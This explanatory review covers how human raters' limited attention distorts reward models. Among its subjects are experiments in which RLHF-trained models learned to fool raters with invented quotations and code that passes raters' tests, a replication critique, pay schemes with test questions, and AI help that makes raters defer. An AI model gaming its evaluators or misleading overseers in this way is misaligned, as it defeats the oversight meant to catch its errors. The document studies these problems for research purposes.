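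The experiment also included programs that visibly failed the checks, which allows a rough test of whether a failure makes people look harder. When a silent defect came right after a visible failure, participants fixed it in 12 of 24 cases. When a task with a correct program came in between, they fixed it in 1 of 11. The difference would make sense if a failure briefly raised people's estimate of how often the agent makes mistakes. However, the 11 cases came from only six people, and participants fixed about the same share of silent defects before a visible failure (39%) as after one (40%).

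### Differences that take training to recognize

Some differences between replies are hard to notice even when there are no facts to look up. Chi, Ganesan and colleagues (2026), in *What Users Cannot See*, studied a language model's replies to people who had written about their distress on Reddit. They examined whether a reply endorsed the writer's interpretation of events, for example by agreeing that a friend had acted out of spite. Such a reply can sound supportive while reinforcing a belief that adds to the distress.

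Ninety-four US adults judged 90 replies, about three adults per reply, and two clinically trained annotators judged 60 of the same replies. The form asked everyone directly about several kinds of endorsement. When both clinically trained annotators found a kind of endorsement in a reply, a majority of the lay raters also found it in 18 of 30 instances (60%, with a 95% confidence interval of 42% to 75%).

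Lay raters also gave almost equal helpfulness scores to replies the model wrote as a friend (2.87 out of 4) and as a therapist (2.78). In a larger set of about 9,000 replies, AI judges found that the friend role produced more endorsement and fewer alternative perspectives. A reward model trained on such helpfulness ratings would learn little preference for the therapist's approach.

Still, the lay raters may have been right about helpfulness. Endorsement can be appropriate when someone has been treated badly, and the two experts agreed only modestly about where it occurred (a weighted kappa of 0.40, where 1 is perfect agreement). The study provides better evidence that lay raters often fail to recognize endorsement than that recognizing it would change their ratings.

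### How training favors what is easy to check

If raters notice a confident tone but miss factual errors, a model trained on their labels will learn more about tone than about facts.

Suppose an accurate answer has a deliberative reward 2 higher than an inaccurate one, but checking the facts takes effort and β is only 0.1. Accuracy then adds 0.2 to the log odds that raters choose an answer. An assertive tone has no deliberative value, but everyone notices it, and it adds 0.6 to the log odds by default. A reward model that fits the votes will therefore add 0.2 to an answer's score for accuracy and 0.6 for assertiveness.

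The developer then trains the language model against these scores, with the usual penalty for moving away from the original model. If τ is the weight on the penalty, the best policy multiplies the original probability of each answer by

e^(score/τ),

and then rescales the probabilities so that they add up to 1. With τ = 0.2, accuracy multiplies an answer's odds by e¹, or about 2.7, and assertiveness multiplies them by e³, or about 20. Suppose that half of the original model's answers were accurate and half were assertive, with no connection between the two. After training, 73% of its answers are accurate and 95% are assertive. Training still improves accuracy, but it changes the tone much more.

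Accuracy can fall when being accurate conflicts with sounding assertive. Suppose the evidence on a question is uncertain, so an accurate answer has to be cautious. The model can give an accurate, cautious answer that scores 0.2 or an inaccurate, assertive one that scores 0.6. If it gave each answer half the time before training, it gives the inaccurate one 88% of the time afterward. This happens even though raters prefer the accurate answer when both have the same tone.

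Training also changes which errors remain. Suppose raters accept 5% of programs with an obvious bug and 60% of programs with a hidden one. If the two kinds are equally common, raters accept 32.5% of faulty programs. Now suppose training removes most of the obvious bugs, so that 80% of the remaining faulty programs have hidden ones. Raters now accept 49% of faulty programs, even if they check just as carefully as before and the model has no intention of deceiving them.

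Hosking and colleagues found some early signs of this in real models. Assertiveness and overall quality scores had a correlation of 0.68. Llama 2, which Meta had trained with RLHF, was also more assertive than a Cohere model at the same quality score. Cohere had used preference scores differently, but the two models also differed in other ways, so the comparison can't show that RLHF was the cause.

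Reward models can also pick up surface cues that raters did not favor. Wu (2026), in *Aligning to Illusions*, trained reward models on public comparison data after swapping some labels at random. With half the labels swapped, the data contained no information about which answers people preferred. Yet a reward model's scores correlated more strongly with answer length (0.39) than when the labels were clean (0.16). Random labels favor neither long nor short answers, so the reward model must have got this tendency from somewhere else, perhaps from its earlier training on text.

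Wu then used the reward models to pick the best of up to 64 answers. When half the labels had been swapped, the chosen answers were no better than random ones, as judged by a reward model trained on the clean labels. But the scores from the model trained on the half-swapped labels kept rising as it had more answers to choose from. A developer who watched only those scores would have thought the answers were improving.

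### An experiment on raters before and after training

In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) measured how training affects raters' mistakes. Raters judged a model's outputs from before and after reinforcement learning, on 250 problems from each of two tasks with known correct answers. They did not know which version had produced an output.

In the reading task, the model chose between two answers to a question about a long passage and argued for its choice. Thirty-five raters, mostly teachers, writers, editors and college students, had three minutes with the passage to decide which answer was right. They earned $3 for a correct judgment and $1.50 for an incorrect one. In the programming task, ten students with Python experience had ten minutes to decide whether a program was correct. They could run it on their own test cases and earned up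 to $9 per program.

For the reading task, Wen and colleagues tried two reward models, one trained on votes from Chatbot Arena and the other on people's judgments of similar arguments. They had too few human judgments to train a reward model for programming. Raters in a pilot study had written an average of 2.4 simple tests per program, so the researchers instead rewarded the model for passing the two easiest tests for each problem. This automatic reward matched raters' verdicts almost as well as the raters matched one another.

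| Task and reward | Change in approval | Raters' error rate | Wrong outputs that raters accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading, Arena votes | +9.4 points | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| Reading, judgments of arguments | +6.0 points | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| Programming, two easy tests | +14.3 points | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

Raters approved more of the model's outputs after it was trained, but the share of correct outputs barely changed. In the programming task, nine of the ten raters made more mistakes judging the trained model's programs.

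Raters may have missed more errors after training because some of the model's faulty programs passed all three to five of the tests a rater wrote. Before training, faulty programs typically failed the first test. In one case, the trained model's program passed only 26.8% of the full set of tests, while the original model's program passed 58.3%, but the rater caught the error only in the original. The trained model's faulty programs were also more tangled and harder to read, so raters had to rely more on testing.

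In another experiment, Wen and colleagues rewarded the model for true correctness. More of its outputs were correct, and the share of wrong outputs that raters accepted rose much less. The problem therefore seems to come from rewarding what is easy to check, not from reinforcement learning in general.

### A failed replication

In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, Chandna, Fluri and Carroll argue that errors in the setup caused much of this effect. In the reading task, the reward model never received the passage, so it could not identify which answers were correct. The language model received only the first 480 or so tokens of passages that averaged about 5,000. According to a check with GPT-4o, this was too little to answer 86% to 88% of the questions, so the model could do little more than guess and argue persuasively for its guess.

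Chandna and colleagues repeated the training with the Arena-based reward model, this time giving the full passage to both the reward model and the language model. They also used a newer language model and let it reason before answering. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72%, but in the original experiment it had stayed near 50%. When they kept the newer model and the reasoning but hid the passage from the reward model again and shortened it for the language model, the language model learned little beyond guessing. They did not repeat the study with human raters, so it is unknown how often the improved model's wrong answers would fool people.

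In another version of the critique, *Do language models really learn to mislead humans via RLHF*, Wen and colleagues replied that they had withheld the passage from the reward model to imitate people who have no time to check a long text.

That is a reasonable way to study complete inattention to the facts (β = 0). But the raters in the study did have the passage, and with only three minutes they judged about 59% of the original model's answers correctly in the Arena condition. The reading results therefore show what can happen when the reward contains no information about the facts, and they probably exaggerate the effect of ordinary inattention.

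The programming result holds up better. Chandna and colleagues found that about 30% of the problem descriptions exceeded the model's input limit, and suggested that a tight limit on output length may have encouraged dense, unreadable code, but they would be somewhat surprised if this explained most of the effect. A bigger limitation is that the model trained on an automatic imitation of raters' tests rather than on raters' labels.

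Chandna and colleagues accept that training on human feedback can create an incentive to mislead people, and that this has happened in commercial systems trained on user feedback.

### How much of this is inattention?

People may also miss errors because they lack access to the facts, lack the skill to recognize a problem, or are misled by a persuasive answer. None of these studies randomly gave some raters more time or higher pay for judging the same outputs, so none measures the effect of inattention directly, though they do help narrow down the other explanations.

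Lack of access to information explains few of the errors that raters missed. Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues let participants in their third study search the web freely. The programmers in both coding studies could read and run the code, and the raters of emotional support could read the full conversation. Lack of access was a serious problem only in Wen and colleagues' reading task, where it affected the reward model more than the raters.

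In the experiment by Dissanayake and colleagues, beginners fixed 17% of the silent defects, intermediate programmers 39% and advanced programmers 57%. But skill can't fully explain these results, because 16 participants fixed one silent defect and missed the other. They reported checking more thoroughly on the task where they succeeded, by an average of 0.93 points on a five-point scale. Participants also spent 10.8 minutes on tasks where they caught the defect and 5.8 minutes on the others. Both comparisons are imperfect, since some defects were much easier to find than others, and fixing a defect itself takes time.

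Participants also improved with practice. They fixed 28% of silent defects in the first round and 51% in the second, after seeing how their earlier programs had done. They were no more likely to make additional checks in the second round, but their checks were more often relevant. Knowing where to look is partly a skill, and it also makes information easier to get, because each minute of checking reveals more. Low skill can therefore have the same effect on β as checking that takes a lot of effort, although extra time will do little for a rater who doesn't know what to look for. Not knowing what to look for is the most likely problem in the study by Chi and colleagues, where raters missed endorsement even though the form asked about it.

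Wen and colleagues' results also show that raters can make more mistakes without putting in less effort. Raters spent an average of 558 seconds on the trained model's programs and 540 on the original's, and wrote slightly more tests for the trained model. Laziness therefore doesn't explain the increase in errors, but limited attention still could. Raters had a limit of 600 seconds, so they had little time left in either case, and the tests they had time to write were the kind the model had learned to pass.

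Persuasion probably played a larger part in the reading task. Random guessing would be wrong half the time, but raters were wrong 58.5% of the time after the model was trained on judgments of arguments. Inattention alone would not make raters do worse than chance, so something in the arguments must have drawn them towards the wrong answers. The trained model invented more convincing quotations and statistics, and raters more often accepted its wrong answers with complete confidence. A rater with enough time could have looked for the quotations in the passage, so persuasion and inattention may have worked together.

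Wu's study of human raters required no special knowledge or outside facts. Fifty people compared pairs of chatbot answers and then explained their choices. In 200 cases, the explanation page presented the answer the rater had rejected as the one they had chosen. Raters detected only 9% of these swaps. One rater chose an answer that linked the name "morning star" to Venus, then praised the rejected answer as "specific and accurate", although it called Lucifer a planet.

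This suggests that many raters retain little of what they have just compared. But 40% of participants showed some awareness that something was wrong, and some may have noticed the swap and assumed they had clicked the wrong button. The study tested whether people recognized their choice afterwards, not whether they saw the relevant differences when they made it.

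## Can pay, checks or statistical correction make up for missing attention?

Raters who overlook errors because checking takes effort might check more if someone paid them to. A developer can instead correct for raters' limits afterwards by giving less weight to labels that look unreliable. The theory behind both approaches is well developed, but most of the evidence comes from easy comparisons or simulated people.

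### Paying for effort that the company cannot see

A company that buys labels can't see how carefully a rater read the answers. Economists analyze such situations with the principal–agent model, in which the principal (here the company) sets the terms of pay and the agent (here the rater) then decides how hard to work.

*Incentivizing High-Quality Human Annotations with Golden Questions* (Liu, Cai and colleagues, 2025) applies this model to comparison labels. It represents a rater's effort as a commitment level θ between 0 and 1. In one version, the rater judges a share θ of the comparisons carefully and answers the rest at random. In another, θ multiplies the reward gap in the Bradley–Terry formula. There, θ plays the same role as the attention multiplier β, except that θ has one value for all of the rater's comparisons.

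The rater chooses θ to maximize the average of

G(w) − E(θ),

where w is the pay, G(w) is what the pay is worth to the rater, and E(θ) is the effort. The company wants good labels for little money, but it has to offer enough for the rater to take the job. If it could observe θ, it would agree on a level and pay a fixed sum for it. Since it can't, the pay has to depend on something visible, such as the rater's answers to test questions, and a careful rater may get some of those wrong through bad luck.

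Most people prefer a certain payment to a gamble with the same average, so the company has to pay raters extra for this risk. The extra cost is roughly proportional to the variance of the pay. A rater who didn't mind risk would need no extra pay, and a single test question would then be enough.

### Why extra test questions help so slowly

In the usual bonus scheme, the company mixes n test questions with known answers into the work and estimates θ from the rater's replies. The rater gets base pay, plus a bonus if the estimate exceeds a threshold t.

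If the rater's effort stayed fixed at a level above the threshold, the chance of missing the bonus through bad luck would fall exponentially as n grew. But a more accurate test also makes it safe for the rater to ease off. To see how much, suppose the estimate follows a bell curve centered on θ with a standard deviation of 1/√n. Let x = √n(θ − t), which is the rater's safety margin in standard deviations, let φ(x) be the height of the standard bell curve at x, and let W be what the bonus is worth to the rater. A little more commitment raises the expected bonus at a rate of W√n φ(x). The rater adds effort until this equals the extra effort it takes:

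W√n φ(x) = E′(θ).

As n grows, φ(x) must shrink in proportion to 1/√n, so x grows only in proportion to √(log n). The chance of missing the bonus is about φ(x)/x, so it falls in proportion to 1/√(n log n).

For example, suppose E′(θ) equals W. With 100 test questions, the rater keeps a margin of 1.66 standard deviations and misses the bonus 4.8% of the time. With 400 questions, that would drop to 0.04% if the threshold and the rater's effort stayed the same. But the rater would work less at that threshold, so the company has to raise it to maintain the same effort. The rater then misses the bonus 2.1% of the time, a little less than half as often as with 100 questions.

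Liu, Cai and colleagues prove that this rate holds for a broad class of estimates and that no bonus scheme can guarantee a better one. *How Humans Help LLMs* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) shows that a different kind of contract can. If pay rises in proportion to the share of test questions passed, the company's loss from not seeing the rater's effort shrinks as 1/n, the fastest rate possible for any contract when raters can choose any level of effort. The variance of an average over n questions is proportional to 1/n, and this contract has no threshold for the rater to approach.

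### Clear answers and ordinary looks

Test questions need answers that careful people agree on. Suppose a careful rater picks output A with probability p, and an expert who supplies the "correct" answer picks it with probability p_e. Liu, Wang and colleagues show that the rater and the expert agree with probability

½ + 2θ(p − ½)(p_e − ½).

If both probabilities are 95%, a fully committed rater agrees with the expert 90.5% of the time, and a rater who tosses a coin agrees 50% of the time. If both are 55%, the fully committed rater agrees only 50.5% of the time, and telling the two raters apart would take a very large number of questions.

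Real comparisons are often of the second kind. Liu, Wang and colleagues estimated the preference probabilities in four public datasets, mostly with reward models, and calculated how many labels per rater even an ideal inspector would have to check. The number was between 100 and 500 for three of the datasets. If a rater produces 1,000 labels a week, a company that can afford to have experts check several hundred of them might as well have the experts do the rating.

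They propose giving raters some comparisons twice and checking whether the answers match. They calculate that this needs fewer checks than expert inspection over a wide range of settings, especially when preferences are close to even. The calculations assume that careless raters choose at random. A rater who always picks the more polished answer, without reading either one closely, would repeat every choice and pass.

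Test questions must also look like ordinary ones, or raters can concentrate on the tests and answer the rest carelessly. Companies need many of them, since raters can share the answers to a small set. Liu, Cai and colleagues suggest using a few tens to a hundred, and propose an automatic way to find them. A reward model scores all the pairs, and the company picks the ones the model is most confident about. In most of the six datasets they tried, the model agreed with the recorded preference on more than 90% of the most confident tenth of pairs.

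### An experiment with 90 raters

Liu, Cai and colleagues studied this with 90 people recruited through Prolific, a website for online studies. Each person made nine comparisons, judging which of two answers was safer. Two of the nine were test questions. For half of the participants, the test questions looked like all the others. For the other half, an added sentence identified the same two questions as attention checks and gave the response to select. Everyone could earn a bonus worth half the base pay by getting both test questions right.

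| Test questions | Accuracy on the other seven: people who passed | People who failed | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary-looking | 92.2% | 81.1% | 11.1 points |
| Labeled as attention checks | 90.3% | 83.3% | 7.0 points |

Liu, Cai and colleagues conclude that ordinary-looking questions are better for identifying good raters. That is plausible, but the two gaps differ by only about four points, which could easily be due to chance with 45 people in each group and seven scored comparisons per person.

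The experiment also doesn't show whether the bonus made anyone work harder, because it had no group without a bonus. But Liu, Cai and colleagues cite Harris (2011), which found that rewards based on such questions made crowdworkers more accurate at human-resources tasks.

### Obvious tests reward skimming

All nine comparisons in the Prolific experiment were clear-cut. A reward model gave the better answer a probability above 99.99% in the test questions and above 90% in the rest. The results therefore indicate who pays attention to visible differences, but not who would catch a less obvious error, such as a wrong dose in the ninth paragraph.

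A bonus gives raters little reason to check carefully when the test questions have obvious answers. Suppose a rater earns a bonus for answering at least nine of ten such questions correctly. A rater who skims gets each question right 98% of the time, and one who checks everything gets each right 99.5% of the time. Checking therefore raises the chance of earning the bonus only from 98.4% to 99.9%, so the bonus would have to be worth about 66 times the extra effort to justify it.

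Now suppose that five of the ten questions contain a hidden wrong dose, which skimmers catch 55% of the time and careful raters 88% of the time. Skimmers then have a 24% chance of earning the bonus and careful raters an 88% chance, so a bonus worth 1.6 times the extra effort is enough to make careful rating worthwhile. The bonus would reward the attention the company wants, as long as raters couldn't tell which comparisons were tests.

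A hidden wrong dose meets the requirement for a good test question because anyone with a reference book can establish which of two doses is right, even if the error isn't obvious. The automatic selection method would probably leave it out, though. If raters missed such errors when they produced the reward model's training data, the model will give the two answers similar scores or score the wrong one much higher. Companies would have to plant the errors themselves or ask experts to find them.

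Neither of the 2025 papers tests whether obvious questions encourage skimming, and their models rule it out by assuming that each rater has the same commitment level across all comparisons. An experiment could randomly assign raters to no bonus, a bonus based on obvious questions, or a bonus based on hidden errors, and count the hidden errors each group caught in other comparisons.

Paying for accuracy on hard questions doesn't guarantee accurate judgments either. Wen and colleagues paid raters in their reading task twice as much for a correct judgment, but with so little time per question, they still accepted many wrong answers. Every rater had the same pay terms, so the study doesn't show how much the extra pay helped.

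### The rationality coefficient

The other remedy is to accept the labels as they are and build the rater's limits into the statistics. Researchers who train robots from human behavior often do this with a rationality coefficient, also written β. A person with this coefficient chooses A over B with probability

e^(βr_A) / (e^(βr_A) + e^(βr_B)).

Dividing the top and bottom by e^(βr_A) turns this into σ(β(r_A − r_B)), which is Xing's formula without a default. The main difference is that robotics researchers usually assign one coefficient to a person or a type of feedback, while Xing's attention multiplier can change with every comparison.

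Many studies set the coefficient to 1. In *The Effect of Modeling Human Rationality Level on Learning Rewards*, Ghosal, Zurek and colleagues (2022) examined the effects of this in small simulated worlds made of colored squares. A robot had to infer how much a simulated person valued each color from the person's comparisons, demonstrations or decisions to stop the robot. When the person was much noisier than the robot assumed, the robot's inferences were poor. A robot that first estimated the coefficient did almost as well as one that was given the true value.

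### Why it is safer to underestimate attention

Ghosal and colleagues found that overestimating the coefficient did more harm than underestimating it. A robot that assumes too high a coefficient can reject the true reward function because of one mistake, since the probability of the mistaken choice under that function falls exponentially as the assumed coefficient rises. If the person never makes mistakes, the true reward function fits the choices as well as any other, whatever coefficient the robot assumes.

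Suppose a developer knows that one of the two medical answers is better by 2, considers either equally likely to be the better one, and sees a single label. Log loss measures how good the developer's updated belief is. To calculate it, take the negative logarithm of the probability given to the truth and average it over the labels that might come up. Lower is better, and a developer who ignores the label has a log loss of 0.693.

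| Rater's actual β | Developer assumes β = 0.1 | Developer assumes β = 1 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.688 | 1.027 |
| 1 | 0.622 | 0.365 |

Overestimating how careful a careless rater is leaves a developer worse off than having no label, whereas a developer who underestimates a careful rater still learns something, though much of the label is wasted. The usual Bradley–Terry fit sets β to 1 for every comparison, which overestimates raters' care on hidden pairs.

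*Human irrationality* (Chan, Critch and Dragan, 2021) found a similar result for systematic errors. It simulated people with particular biases, such as caring only about the near future or being too optimistic about chance events. A learner that treated their errors as random noise could do worse than one that made no inference at all. A learner that knew the type of bias did better, even if it had the strength slightly wrong.

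Some biased people revealed more about their goals than perfectly rational people did. In one example, a rational driver behaves the same way whether or not they like speed, but a shortsighted driver who likes speed starts to overtake too early, which reveals the preference.

A rater's default is also a systematic error, and a developer who knows its size can subtract it. In the earlier example of a polished but unsafe medical answer, the safer answer had log odds of −0.1. Removing the 0.3 that the format contributed to the unsafe answer gives log odds of 0.2 in favor of the safer one. The developer would still need about 400 labels to estimate this 0.2 with a standard error of 0.1.

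### Calibrating on known rewards

Labels alone determine only the product βΔ, so estimating β requires some comparisons where the reward gap Δ is known. Ghosal and colleagues told people which reward function to pursue, collected their feedback, and chose the β that made that feedback most probable. They then used this β to infer rewards the robot did not know.

They tried this with seven people, who each gave five demonstrations and five comparisons for each of five reward functions. Calibration helped with the demonstrations, which people gave using deliberately slippery controls. It made little difference to the comparisons, because people answered nearly all of them correctly. The study therefore supports calibration for difficult feedback, but provides no evidence about whether it helps with hard comparisons.

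A calibrated β is also useful only to the extent that it fits the real task. In the simulations, the best-fitting β stayed about the same across reward functions for shortsighted people but varied widely for optimistic ones.

A company that calibrated β on obvious test questions would have the same problem. If a rater gets 98% of these questions right when the gap is 2, the implied β is about 1.9. That is almost twenty times the 0.1 that the same rater might have on answers with a hidden wrong dose.

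### Letting β vary by comparison

The method that Horter and colleagues published in May 2026 lowers β when an AI judge suspects that the chosen answer reflects a cognitive bias. If D is the judge's estimated probability of this, the formula for the larger of their two datasets was

β = σ(30 × (0.4 − D)).

β works almost like a switch. It is 0.998 when D is 0.2 and 0.002 when D is 0.6, so the reward model learns normally from labels with the lower D and practically ignores those with the higher D.

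The larger dataset covers 29 types of bias, with about 2,900 questions held back for testing. Each question has one sound answer and one biased answer. Horter and colleagues generated the labels themselves rather than collecting them from people, and made three out of four favor the biased answer. They trained a reward model on these labels, used it to train a small language model, and measured how often that model gave the sound answer.

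| Training | Sound answers |
|---|---|
| None | 42.4% |
| Labels with β fixed at 1 | 1.8% |
| Labels with β set by the judge | 67.6% |

The gain depended on how well the judge recognized each bias. It exceeded 80 percentage points for all 21 biases the judge recognized with more than 85% accuracy, and was at most 1 point for the four it recognized with less than 55% accuracy. On a smaller dataset with only 21 test questions, the method reached 49.2%, compared with about 10% for fixed values of β.

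Horter and colleagues also tried a version in which β depended on how likely a question was to trigger a bias, regardless of which answer the simulated rater had chosen. This version gave 9.4% sound answers on the smaller dataset, compared with 9.9% when β was fixed at 1.

A calculation for a single question shows why. Suppose three labels favor the biased answer and one favors the sound answer. If all four have the same β, the best-fitting score gap is (ln 3)/β in favor of the biased answer. Lowering β widens this gap, because a 3-to-1 vote implies a bigger difference when raters are inattentive. But if the three biased labels have a β of 0.002 and the sound one has a β of 0.998, the best-fitting gap is about 5.6 in favor of the sound answer.

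The method therefore works because the judge can identify the biased answer, using information about the answers that the simulated raters didn't provide. On the larger dataset, the judge could do this in 82% of pairs, while only 25% of the labels were right. Horter and colleagues compared their method with fixed and random values of β, but not with the simpler option of discarding the labels and training on the judge's choices, so it is unclear how much the labels contributed.

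β here is a weight for how far to trust a label, so it doesn't strictly describe a rater either. A rationality coefficient predicts how likely a person is to choose each answer, so it has to be the same whichever answer they choose. This β depends on the choice, so the two probabilities don't add up to one.

### When is correction worth doing?

Researchers who know the attention multiplier β for each pair can correct the distortions that uneven attention causes. In the earlier example with three answers, the log odds were 0.4 for A over B, 0.4 for A over C and 2 for B over C, and an ordinary reward model wrongly ranked B first. The multipliers were 0.4, 0.2 and 2. Dividing each log odds by its multiplier gives the true gaps of 1, 2 and 1, which put A first.

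This correction relies on information already in the labels, and Xing shows that there is none to recover when β = 0. When β is small but positive, dividing by it magnifies the sampling error along with the gap, so the developer still needs as many labels as before.

Reweighting can help a lot when only some of the raters checked carefully. Suppose 25 of 100 raters check the dose in two medical answers, and 88% of them choose the safer one. The other 75 skim, and 70% of them choose the more polished but unsafe answer. The safer answer gets 44.5% of the votes and loses. If the developer can identify the skimmers, perhaps by using test questions with hidden errors, and ignores their labels, the safer answer gets 88%.

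Giving unreliable labels less weight can also help when raters noticed the same kind of error elsewhere. If they catch wrong doses in short answers but miss them in long ones, down-weighting the labels on long answers lets the reward model learn mainly from the short ones. The developer loses little, because labels with a low β carry little information, but loses more by misjudging which labels are unreliable and discarding the careful ones.

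If nobody checked the dose in any of the comparisons, the labels should get zero weight as evidence about dosing. The reward model then no longer learns from them to prefer the polished, unsafe answer, which may be an improvement. But the labels still don't show that the other answer is safer, and someone has to look up the dose to establish that.

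## Does AI assistance help raters see more?

If raters don't look up the dose in a medical answer, an AI assistant could do it for them. It could quote a reference book beside the answers, criticize each answer, or divide a long check into short ones. In rational inattention theory, such help lowers the cost of information, κ, so raters learn more and the attention multiplier β rises.

An assistant that gives its own verdict also lets raters copy it, which is easier than judging the outputs themselves. The verdict then acts as a default η, pulling raters towards one output regardless of the reward gap Δ. If the assistant is usually right, copying it can be as sensible for a rater as trusting fluent answers was in the hidden-error example. But a copied verdict is useless to the developer as a check, because the developer could have collected it directly from the assistant.

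### Attention and deference lead to different mistakes

Suppose one output is better by Δ, and the assistant's verdict adds a pull of strength d towards the output it favors. From log odds = η + βΔ, the log odds that a rater picks the better output are

βΔ + d if the assistant is right, and βΔ − d if it is wrong.

For example, suppose Δ is 2 and β is 0.2 without help, so 60% of raters choose correctly. The table assumes an assistant that is right 80% of the time and compares help that triples β with help that only adds a pull of 0.8.

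| | Assistant right | Assistant wrong | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| No help | 60% | 60% | 60% |
| Help raises β to 0.6 | 77% | 77% | 77% |
| Help adds a pull of 0.8 | 77% | 40% | 70% |

Overall accuracy rises whether raters pay more attention or just defer to the assistant, so a developer who measures nothing else could mistake deference for attention. The two lead to different judgments when the assistant is wrong, which is also when an independent human judgment is most valuable.

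The same formulas can roughly separate the two effects in real data. Suppose help changes the log odds of a correct judgment by u when the assistant is right and by w when it is wrong. Attention then contributes (u + w)/2, and the pull is (u − w)/2. This assumes that help makes the truth easier to see by the same amount in both cases. An assistant probably finds better evidence when it is right, so the calculation may overstate the pull.

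### Evidence without a verdict

*Human-AI Complementarity* (Jain, Bridgers et al., 2025) tested several forms of help with fact-checking. Crowdworkers judged whether 1,918 sentences from Gemini's replies to users were accurate, and trained fact-checkers supplied the correct labels. The assistant was a version of Gemini that split each sentence into claims, searched the web, quoted evidence, explained its reasoning and gave a verdict. It did this up to 50 times per sentence, and its confidence was the share of attempts that agreed.

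On its own, the AI judged 87.7% of the sentences correctly, compared with 80.6% for a majority vote of unassisted raters. But on the 280 sentences where its confidence was 62% or lower, the raters were right 71.3% of the time and the AI 60.5%. Using the raters' answers for those sentences and the AI's for the rest raised overall accuracy to 89.3%. Jain and colleagues chose the 62% cutoff using the same sentences, so they may have slightly overstated the gain.

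They then gave separate groups of raters different parts of the assistant's output. Showing raters the search results and selected quotations, without the assistant's reasoning or verdict, significantly raised average accuracy on the 280 difficult sentences, from 67.3% to 73.3%. No other form of help significantly improved average accuracy on these sentences.

With this evidence, raters' accuracy rose from 71.3% to 79.3% when the assistant's hidden verdict was right. When the verdict was wrong, accuracy was 64.0%, about the same as the 61.5% without help. Raters who also saw the reasoning and verdict reached 86% when the assistant was right, but their odds of judging correctly fell by more than half when it was wrong. By the rough calculation above, attention contributed about 0.27 and the pull 0.16 when raters saw only evidence, compared with 0.07 and 0.84 when they also saw the reasoning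 and verdict.

Every form of help made raters spend longer on each sentence, and those who saw only search results took the longest. This is compatible with rational inattention, since people may gather more information when it becomes easier to get.

Jain and colleagues also offered some raters a bonus worth an hour's pay if they got at least 80% of their judgments right. Among unassisted raters, the bonus had no significant effect on overall accuracy. It raised their accuracy from 61.4% to 67.1% on the sentences the AI got wrong, but this was only just significant (p = 0.049). The bonus did not stop assisted raters from relying too much on the assistant's reasoning and verdict.

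The benefit of evidence also depended on raters' experience. In a later round, when many raters had practiced the task, evidence no longer helped. Showing them everything, including the assistant's confidence, lowered accuracy on difficult sentences from 74.1% to 70.0%. Practice may also explain part of the study's best result, 91.3% for the AI combined with evidence-assisted raters, because people from earlier rounds could take part.

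### Assistance on safety tasks

A larger study from October 2026 found much more deference. In *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety*, Shi, Christ and colleagues (2026) collected 35,613 judgments from 416 raters on 3,957 items. The tasks included recognizing deceptive messages, deciding whether a household robot should refuse an instruction, and checking facts about different cultures. Three people judged each item without help, another three judged it with one kind of AI help, and another three with a second kind. The most common answer in each group of three counted as the group's answer.

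In one condition, raters saw up to three candidate answers from Claude Sonnet 4.6, each with a short reason. The answers appeared in random order, without the model's confidence. In the other, Gemini 3 Flash divided the task into smaller questions, filled in the answers it was confident about, and left the rest to the rater. The table shows how group accuracy changed with help.

| Help | All items | Items the model got right | Items the model got wrong |
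|---|---|---|---|
| Candidate answers from Sonnet | 62.5% → 61.7% | 76% → 84% | 36.7% → 20.6% |
| Smaller questions from Gemini | 62.5% → 64.5% | 78% → 89% | 36.2% → 21.8% |

Overall accuracy barely changed, but the groups corrected far fewer of the models' errors. The pull is about 0.63 for the candidate answers and 0.79 for the smaller questions, while attention's contribution is close to zero (−0.17 and 0.07). These numbers are approximate, partly because Shi and colleagues tested each model separately, so its answer in that test could differ from the advice raters saw.

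Raters who were offered alternative answers did not choose among them carefully. On a deception dataset, when Sonnet's top answer was wrong but another candidate was right, raters who picked a candidate chose the correct one only 11% of the time, even though they could not see which answer was Sonnet's top one. Presumably the explanation behind that answer also convinced them. Dividing the task into smaller questions left raters with little to do. For the questions about cultures, Gemini had already answered 96% of the smaller ones.

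In one conversation, a chatbot gave an answer about eating disorders that assumed the user was male, then said it had no information about the user's gender. All three unassisted raters recognized this as deceptive. Sonnet's preferred answer was that the statement was truthful, and two of the three raters who saw its candidate answers agreed, even though the correct answer was also on their screens.

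AI assistance can be dangerous when the task is to stop something harmful. For detailed but unsafe robot instructions, group accuracy fell from 89.7% without help to 81.2% with candidate answers and 84.9% with smaller questions.

The effect varied widely between tasks. Both kinds of help raised accuracy by more than 30 percentage points on questions about when to treat groups of people differently, but candidate answers lowered accuracy by 26.3 points on a set of factual questions. The assistant had no search tool for the factual questions, so it could offer plausible answers but no new evidence.

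#### How reliable is the comparison?

Shi and colleagues ran each condition as a separate study over about a month, and their records don't show that they assigned people at random, so the groups could have differed in skill. On the robot instructions, 11 people provided all the unassisted ratings, compared with 43 on the smaller questions. But less skilled raters should do worse on all items, whereas the assisted groups did better than the unassisted groups when the model was right and worse when it was wrong.

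Small mistakes in preparing the data could also have reversed some results. In one dataset, older ratings gave the unassisted groups about seven votes per item instead of three, which made them look more accurate. In another, the software discarded 25.8% of the unassisted answers because of their format but almost none of the answers to the smaller questions. The researchers found and corrected both problems.

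Only one of the eight datasets asked raters to compare two outputs. Raters had to predict which of two replies a user had preferred, and on the test items the groups did about as well as chance with or without help, possibly because they could not see the earlier conversation. The study therefore provides better evidence about judging single answers than about comparisons.

### Choosing between human and AI answers

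Developers can also collect human and AI answers separately and choose one for each item, which is called routing. In the data from Shi and colleagues, Sonnet was right on 65.3% of items, and unassisted groups were right on another 12.7%. A perfect router would therefore be right on 78.0% of items.

A real router has to decide without knowing the correct answer, so its accuracy is

AI accuracy + errors it corrects − correct answers it replaces with wrong ones,

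with all three measured as shares of the items. The unassisted groups were wrong on 15.5% of items that Sonnet got right, so a careless router can easily do more harm than good.

Shi and colleagues tried 260 combinations of datasets, confidence measures and human–AI pairings. Even when they picked the best routing rule for each combination after seeing the test results, accuracy averaged 0.3 percentage points below that of the better single source. Some combinations gained a little accuracy, but far less than they would have with perfect routing.

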